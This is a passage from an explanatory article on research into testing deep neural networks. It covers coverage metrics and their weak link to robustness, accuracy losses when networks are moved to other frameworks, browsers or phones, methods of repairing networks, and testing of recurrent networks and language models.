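*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) was the largest of the early critical studies and took 6,100 GPU hours. The researchers trained 25 networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave them a total of 100 networks. They computed 25 metrics, including eight for coverage and two kinds of robustness score. One of the robustness scores, CLEVER, estimates how small a change to an input can alter a network's answer.

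Neuron coverage had a slight negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The only positive correlation between any coverage measure and robustness was a weak one, for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

This part of the study has limited bearing on testing. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every network and found that the networks these images covered well were no more robust than the others, but a developer has one network and wants to know which of several test sets is better. Their second analysis comes closer to that question. They compared how much each set of adversarial examples raised coverage with how much retraining on it raised robustness, and found no positive correlation for any coverage measure. They suggest this may be partly because retraining can in effect produce a different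 network.

The short paper *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the weak link between coverage and failures. It reports that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs are very sparse there. If failures are everywhere in that space, reaching a new section does not indicate that testing is closer to finding one. The paper attributes the failures found in earlier work mainly to searches designed to produce adversarial examples, which is also the natural reading of DeepXplore's results.

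In *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test, which was to raise coverage deliberately. They did this by adding a term to existing attacks that rewarded more varied neuron activity. As neuron coverage rose, the tests exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and produced predictions more biased towards particular classes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns neuron coverage and not DeepGauge's finer measures.

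### Failures that retraining did not repair

Coverage can be used to guide test generation as well as to score tests. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) compared tools that use coverage to generate tests with gradient-based attacks, which calculate how each part of the input affects the network's error and change the input accordingly. The attacks were better at uncovering failures and at supplying inputs for retraining. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), confirmed the result on nine networks and four datasets, including one with higher-resolution images.

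The same experiments produced the best argument for keeping the coverage-driven tools. When the researchers retrained networks on gradient-based examples, the networks still failed on the inputs that coverage-driven tools had found. Yan and colleagues thought this was because those tools can make changes that lack a smooth mathematical form, which gradient-based attacks cannot. The replication tested this explanation by restricting the coverage-driven tools to smooth changes, and retraining on gradient-based examples still did not repair the failures.

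A developer who defends a network only against gradient-based attacks therefore leaves some failures in place. Coverage may not be the reason testing tools find these failures, though. A tool like DeepHunter combines coverage with a set of image changes, and the same changes applied at random might expose the same failures. To tell whether coverage helps, researchers would need to run such a tool with and without its coverage feedback, for the same number of attempts.

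Ma's group, meanwhile, looked for a better measure than counting neurons, and in 2022 it proposed Neuron Path Coverage. This measure represents the internal decision structure that a network follows for a given input, much as a path through a program's branches shows how the program reached its result. It is closer to the "decision logic" of the 2018 paper than a count of separate outputs. It is also a more plausible response to the clown example, in which the nose and colour matter because of how the network combines them.

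### A score that can fall

Another measure, Neural Coverage or NLC, dates from 2023 and does away with thresholds and sections altogether. It is based on covariance, which describes how much two neurons' outputs vary together over the tests (for a neuron paired with itself, covariance is the variance, or spread, of its outputs). For a layer $l$ with $m$ neurons,

$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

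and the score for the network is the sum over its layers. NLC has no settings to choose, which avoids the trouble with surprise coverage, and it did better than older measures in its developers' experiments.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that the variance of neuron outputs is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, for a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests.

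NLC's developers had proposed updating the score only when it rises and discarding the other tests, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score goes from 25 to 62.5, but if they come last, the tool discards them and the score stays at 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot turn it into a percentage or use it to decide when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that it could still help a program generate varied tests, where a stopping point matters less.

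They also dispute how NLC's developers tested it. The developers assumed that some test sets were more diverse than others and judged each measure by whether it ranked the sets in the expected order. A measure can pass that test without being any better at exposing failures, since diversity and coverage are different.

If coverage must never fall as tests are added, a test set that contains another always scores at least as high as the smaller one, which is what went wrong in DeepGauge's experiment. Such a measure suits a developer tracking progress while adding to one test set, but anyone using it to compare different test sets has to keep them the same size.

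Keeping test sets the same size is harder with language models, because it is unclear what to count as one input. In DeepGauge's scheme, each neuron in an image classifier such as LeNet-4 produces one output per image. A language model computes new outputs for every token, so ten prompts of 1,000 tokens each could give a neuron 10,000 outputs, as many as the whole MNIST test set would, while testing only ten requests. Counting separate outputs also ignores the order of the tokens, which matters. Ma co-developed DeepStellar for recurrent networks and LUNA for language models, which instead model how a network moves from one internal state to the next.

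## Deployment, repair and language models in the later research, 2018 to 2026

Developers often test a neural network and then convert it for a phone or a web browser, so users run a different version from the one tested. In their 2018 agenda, Ma and colleagues asked whether the converted version still behaves like the original. A month later, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2018), four of whom had co-written the agenda, gave a first answer in *An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms*.

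They ran four image classifiers on a server, in the Chrome browser, on two Android phones and on an iPhone. Accuracy hardly changed. ResNet-20, which classifies the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, scored 83.05 per cent both on the server and in Chrome. Quantization lowered a network's accuracy by at most 0.04 percentage points. The researchers also converted networks trained in the Theano framework to TensorFlow and Torch, which changed none of the predictions on the test data. A larger study the following year had less reassuring results.

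### ResNet-20 in CNTK and in the browser

In *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2019) used seven networks, four frameworks, six mobile devices and three browsers. They trained each network five times in each framework, with the same settings, and kept the best run. Accuracy was similar across frameworks, though for the image classifier VGG-16 it ranged from 82.77 per cent in CNTK to 86.52 per cent in MXNet. Speed varied far more. A recurrent network that classifies film reviews took 3.5 seconds to process 10,000 reviews in MXNet and 115 seconds in CNTK, and it ran out of memory in PyTorch.

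To separate the effect of the framework from the effect of training, they converted the TensorFlow networks to the other three frameworks with a tool that keeps the weights identical. Most copies were as accurate as the originals, but ResNet-20 fell from 82.66 to 74.35 per cent in CNTK. It also fell to 77.08 per cent when they moved it to a browser. In each case they took an image that the two versions classified differently and compared the outputs layer by layer:

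| ResNet-20 on one image | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| CNTK: one output of the first activation layer | 2.50329142 | 2.50329163 |
| CNTK: final score for class 0 | 5.757 | 1.921 |
| CNTK: final score for class 8 | 4.199 | 4.967 |
| Chrome: one output of the first layer | −1.47859037 | −1.47859049 |
| Chrome: final score for class 7 | 8.464 | 2.481 |
| Chrome: final score for class 2 | 5.100 | 3.761 |

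The network picks the class with the highest score. By CIFAR-10's usual class numbering, the CNTK copy therefore misclassified an aeroplane as a ship, and the network running in Chrome misclassified a horse as a bird.

Guo and colleagues concluded that deep networks can amplify small differences in computation. Suppose each layer multiplies the error in its input by $g$ and adds a rounding error $r$ of its own. After $L$ layers, an initial error $e_0$ has become

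$$e_L = g^L e_0 + r\,(1 + g + \dots + g^{L-1})$$

Without further rounding, $g$ would have to be about 2.3 for the first error in the table to grow into the 3.8 gap in the class 0 score within twenty layers, which is possible but high. A single layer that computes something slightly different from the original could also produce this pattern.

That seems to be what happened in the browsers. Accuracy fell to the same figure, 77.08 per cent, in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, so the cause was probably outside the individual browsers. The researchers reported the problem to the developers of TensorFlow.js, Google's library for running networks in browsers. The developers acknowledged a bug in how WebGL, the browser's interface to the graphics chip, handled 1×1 convolutions, which apply weights to one position of an image at a time. ResNets often use these convolutions in the shortcuts that carry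 a signal past several layers, while LeNet and VGG-16 normally have none, which would explain why only ResNet-20 lost accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not identify a specific fault behind the larger loss in CNTK.

ResNet-20 had lost no accuracy in Chrome a year earlier. Processing the test images took 201 seconds in that first study and 23 in the second, so the browser may have been doing the arithmetic differently, perhaps without WebGL. If so, a developer who tested the app in 2018 and then updated the library could have lost more than five points of accuracy without changing the network.

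The recurrent networks could not run on phones because the conversion stopped with an "unsupported operation" error. This failure is a nuisance for developers, but it is much safer than ResNet-20's, which produced no error message.

### Inputs chosen to make two versions disagree

On phones, the image classifiers did well on the standard tests, even after quantization. Guo and colleagues then used two fuzzers, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, to generate altered images that would expose differences between the original networks and the phone versions. They made 25,000 for each of the two digit readers and 28,000 for each of the two networks trained on CIFAR-10. These were the results on one Android phone, the Nexus 6P:

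| Accuracy (%) | Standard tests, before quantization | After | Generated tests, before quantization | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 98.70 | 98.69 | 87.42 | 82.32 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.13 | 99.13 | 89.24 | 83.31 |
| ResNet-20 | 83.05 | 83.06 | 77.70 | 73.49 |
| VGG-16 | 84.20 | 84.19 | 79.25 | 75.28 |

LeNet-5's drop of about six points does not mean that users would see six more errors in every hundred digits. Even if a quantized network disagreed with the original on only one ordinary image in 10,000, a program that tries millions of variations and keeps those on which the two networks disagree could fill a test set with them. Guo and colleagues report that the drops are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but significance does not measure how often such images occur in use.

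Some of the images may no longer be digits. At a 2024 meeting in Japan, Vincenzo Riccio of the University of Udine warned that test generators can produce inputs that nobody would recognise as belonging to the task (Arcaini, Jin and Ma, 2024, *Trustworthy Machine Learning System Engineering Techniques for Practical Applications*). Developers learn very little from a model's wrong answer on such an input.

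Even so, the result shows that two versions of a network aren't interchangeable just because they score equally on standard tests. This matters most where someone could gain from an error, as with the clinic in the skin app example, because an attacker can run the same kind of search. Ma and others also built DiffChaser (2019), which looks specifically for inputs on which two networks disagree.

Developers accept these risks because quantization saves space and often time. On a Huawei Mate 20X, it cut VGG-16's running time on the standard test images from 1,596 seconds to 323. On an iPhone 8, it increased the running time slightly, from 1,144 seconds to 1,210. Guo and colleagues could not explain the slowdown and reported it to Apple's Core ML team.

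For the three phones that appear in both studies, most of the 2019 accuracy and timing figures are identical to those of 2018 to the last digit. The researchers had evidently reused them, so the 2019 mobile results do not independently confirm the earlier ones. The 2019 study added three more devices and the generated tests.

### Does the framework affect robustness?

Both studies also compared how well networks from different frameworks resisted attack. The researchers started from images that all the networks classified correctly and attacked them in three ways. One method, Boundary Attack, succeeded every time. To combine the results, they took the success rate $S_A^m$ of each attack $A$ on each network $m$ and rescaled it:

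$$R(m) = \sum_A \frac{S_A^m - \min_A}{\max_A - \min_A}$$

$\min_A$ and $\max_A$ are the attack's lowest and highest success rates across the frameworks. An attack with the same success rate in every framework counts as zero. A lower $R$ means a more robust network. In 2019, CNTK scored between 0.00 and 0.02 on three of the four image classifiers, and Guo and colleagues called its networks generally the most robust.

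This is weak evidence for choosing CNTK. The rescaling hides the size of the differences. If an attack's success rate ranges from 50 to 51 per cent across the frameworks, the scores still range from 0 to 1, just as they would if the rate ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The researchers also attacked only the best of five training runs from each framework, although runs in the same framework may differ in robustness. In Guo and colleagues' 2018 comparison, which did not include CNTK, Torch did best on LeNet-1, Theano on LeNet-5 and TensorFlow on the other two models.

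### Compilers and the training program

A deep learning compiler turns a trained network into fast code for a particular chip, for example by merging several operations into one. A bug in the compiler can make a correct network give wrong answers. Momentum Lab, Ma's research group, published a study of common bugs in these compilers in 2021. In 2022, it published a study of how developers use and build TVM, a widely used open-source compiler. Ma also co-wrote a 2023 paper on dependency bugs, which arise when the pieces of software a network runs on are incompatible.

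The agenda's question about training, which was how developers can find a bug that only makes a network a little worse, was harder. One approach is to run the same network on different software and compare the results. CRADLE, a tool from another group, does this to detect bugs in deep learning libraries and locate them in the code. The method can find a framework that multiplies incorrectly, but not a mistake in the developers' own program, such as the swapped red and blue in the skin app, because every framework would train on the same wrong colours.

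### Repairing a network

Finding a failure is only half of maintenance. Ordinary program repair treats all existing tests as binding, so a repair must not break anything that worked. If $B$ is the set of test inputs that the old network classified correctly, the new network $h'$ must satisfy

$$h'(x) = c(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in B$$

where $c(x)$ is the correct label. The retrained skin app, with 80 errors instead of 100 but 50 of them new, would fail this test. The participants who discussed repair at the 2024 meeting thought the rule worked well for small software bugs but was too limiting for improving a network on a complex task.

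Without it, developers need some other way to decide whether a new version is better. The meeting's organisers, one of whom was Ma, wanted requirements ranked by the hazard that would follow from breaking them. One way to apply this is to give each error a weight $w_i$ for the harm it does and compare the totals:

$$H(h) = \sum_{i:\, h(x_i) \neq c(x_i)} w_i$$

Someone has to choose how much each kind of error counts. Suppose a missed melanoma counts 50 and an unnecessary referral counts 1. If the old version's 100 errors are 10 missed melanomas and 90 unnecessary referrals, its total is 590. If the new version misses 15 melanomas and makes 65 unnecessary referrals, its total is 815. The new version would be more accurate, with 80 errors instead of 100, but also more dangerous.

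Arcaini and colleagues list several ways to repair a network. Adding training data works but costs a lot, and changing the network's architecture means exploring a huge number of possible designs. Momentum Lab has tried versions of both. DeepRepair (2022) takes the visual style of images on which a network failed, such as their blur or noise, applies it to the training images, and retrains the network on the results. DARTSRepair, from the same year, uses a core set of failures to guide an automatic search for a better architecture.

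Both methods can alter the whole network. Fuyuki Ishikawa of Japan's National Institute of Informatics described a more selective approach at the meeting. A carmaker may care especially about one kind of error, such as failing to see a person in front of the car. Retraining gives engineers little control over that error because it "shuffles" an enormous number of parameters. His project, Engineerable AI, instead looks for the weights responsible for critical errors and changes those. The repair group considered this kind of method effective for conservative updates.

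The group had not settled what counts as a fault in a neural network. Unlike a line of code, which is right or wrong, a weight can only be closer to or further from a better value. Some participants held that nobody can say a fault lies in a part of the network without a specification for that part. One suggestion was to derive the specification afterwards from what the trained part appears to do. This might help to find a part that behaves inconsistently, but if the part has learned to recognise ink circles instead of melanomas, the specification will define that as correct behaviour.

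### From film reviews to language models

Image classifiers process each picture separately. A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that depends on everything it has read so far. DeepStellar (2019), which Ma developed with Liu, Zhao and others, groups similar states together and records how the network moves between the groups on its training data. The estimated probability of going from group $a$ to group $b$ is

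$$\hat{P}(b \mid a) = \frac{N(a \to b)}{\sum_k N(a \to k)}$$

where $N$ counts the observed moves. If the network left group $a$ 200 times and went to group $b$ on 150 of them, the probability is 0.75. When a new review sends the network through moves that rarely or never occurred in training, testers have a reason to look at it more closely.

LUNA applies the idea to language models, whose internal state changes with each token. It also attaches information about output quality to the groups, so that a path through suspicious ones can be used as a warning of problems such as a false answer. Choosing how finely to divide the states is difficult. Coarse groups mix good and bad states, but 100 groups already allow 10,000 possible moves between them, and many will be too rare to give reliable probabilities. An unusual path also doesn't prove that there is an error, since a correct answer to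 an unusual question may involve one too.

### Robots and written requirements

Ma's group has also moved into machines that networks control. Momentum Lab lists FalsifAI (2023), a method for falsification, which means searching for conditions under which a control system breaks a formal requirement. Take the requirement that a car must always stay at least five metres behind the vehicle in front. If $d(t)$ is the distance at time $t$, a tester can measure how close a simulated drive of length $T$ came to breaking it:

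$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \big(d(t) - 5\big)$$

A negative $\rho$ indicates a violation, and a search program can change the other vehicle's speed step by step to lower $\rho$. FalsifAI adds time-aware coverage criteria for the network to help the search reach different kinds of behaviour.

Here testers have a requirement that a program can check, which they lacked for melanomas. The repair group drew the same distinction in 2024. Engineers can often write clear rules for control, such as braking when the car ahead is too close, but for perception they often don't know what accuracy is achievable, let alone acceptable. The braking rule therefore helps only if the car's cameras have detected the car ahead.

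Much of this testing is done in simulators. The conference profile *Lei Ma* lists a 2024 paper on a benchmark for robots that handle objects, built in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Simulation lets researchers crash a robot thousands of times at little cost, but its images and physics differ from those of the real world. Participants at the 2024 meeting also raised the problem of simulator-dependent failures, asking whether a test that fails in one simulator will fail in another.

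### The agenda after 2018

It is hard to establish how much of this research grew out of the agenda. Guo and colleagues cited it in November 2018 for the point that experience with ordinary software does not carry over directly to deep learning, but their study was published only a month after the agenda and must have been largely under way when the agenda appeared. The 2019 deployment study does not cite the agenda, although five of its authors co-wrote the agenda and it cites DeepGauge, DeepMutation and DeepCT.

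The authors could soon also point to the 2019 version of *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* by Liu, Ma and Zhao, and to the machine learning testing survey. The survey covered the testing phase in far more detail and appeared in a leading software engineering journal in January 2022.

The agenda's ideas have lasted. Ma, Paolo Arcaini and Zhi Jin organised the October 2024 meeting at Shonan, which brought together 25 researchers. Like the agenda, their report starts from the observation that this kind of software learns its decision logic from data, and its long-term goal is to make the whole development life cycle "engineerable". The organisers state that some misbehaviour is inevitable. The requirements group asked how to control people's expectations and what to do about requirements that emerge only after a system exists.

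Xiaofei Xie, who had himself worked on DeepHunter and both deployment studies, said that testing methods had found thousands of wrong predictions. He asked how meaningful these errors were and how they could help developers, and he called for better specifications and research into the root causes of errors. His criticism goes further than the usual complaint about coverage because it applies even to a tool that finds failures very efficiently.

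Language models have changed who has to do quality assurance. Nobukazu Yoshioka of Waseda University pointed out that a company may now build an application on somebody else's model without training anything. The company still has to assess the data it puts into its prompts and specify what it requires of the model. In the agenda's life cycle, it has skipped the phases in which it could have checked the training data and monitored the training.

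The Shonan report gives a small example of why such checking is needed. One group drew a spectrum with logic on the far left and neural networks on the far right, and asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explain it. The model's answer instead put neural networks on the far left and symbolic methods on the far right. The report prints this answer and comments that it is consistent, "more or less", with the group's view.

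Ma now describes the work as trustworthy assurance of AI systems "in the LLM era", in the heading of an entry on the website of the Tsukada Laboratory at the University of Tokyo. The entry is part of a project on communication between vehicles and people. Manabu Tsukada leads the project, and Ma is one of three co-investigators. According to *Evolutionary communication infrastructure connecting diverse mobile devices and humans*, a summary from JST, the Japanese agency that funds the project, the researchers will use large AI models to translate messages between vehicles from different makers and to convey a vehicle's intentions to people on the road. They plan to add these functions to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles, and to test the platform in the field and in virtual reality. A mistranslated message could be as serious as a failure to detect a pedestrian, and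 the engineers will again have to decide what counts as a correct translation before they can test for it.
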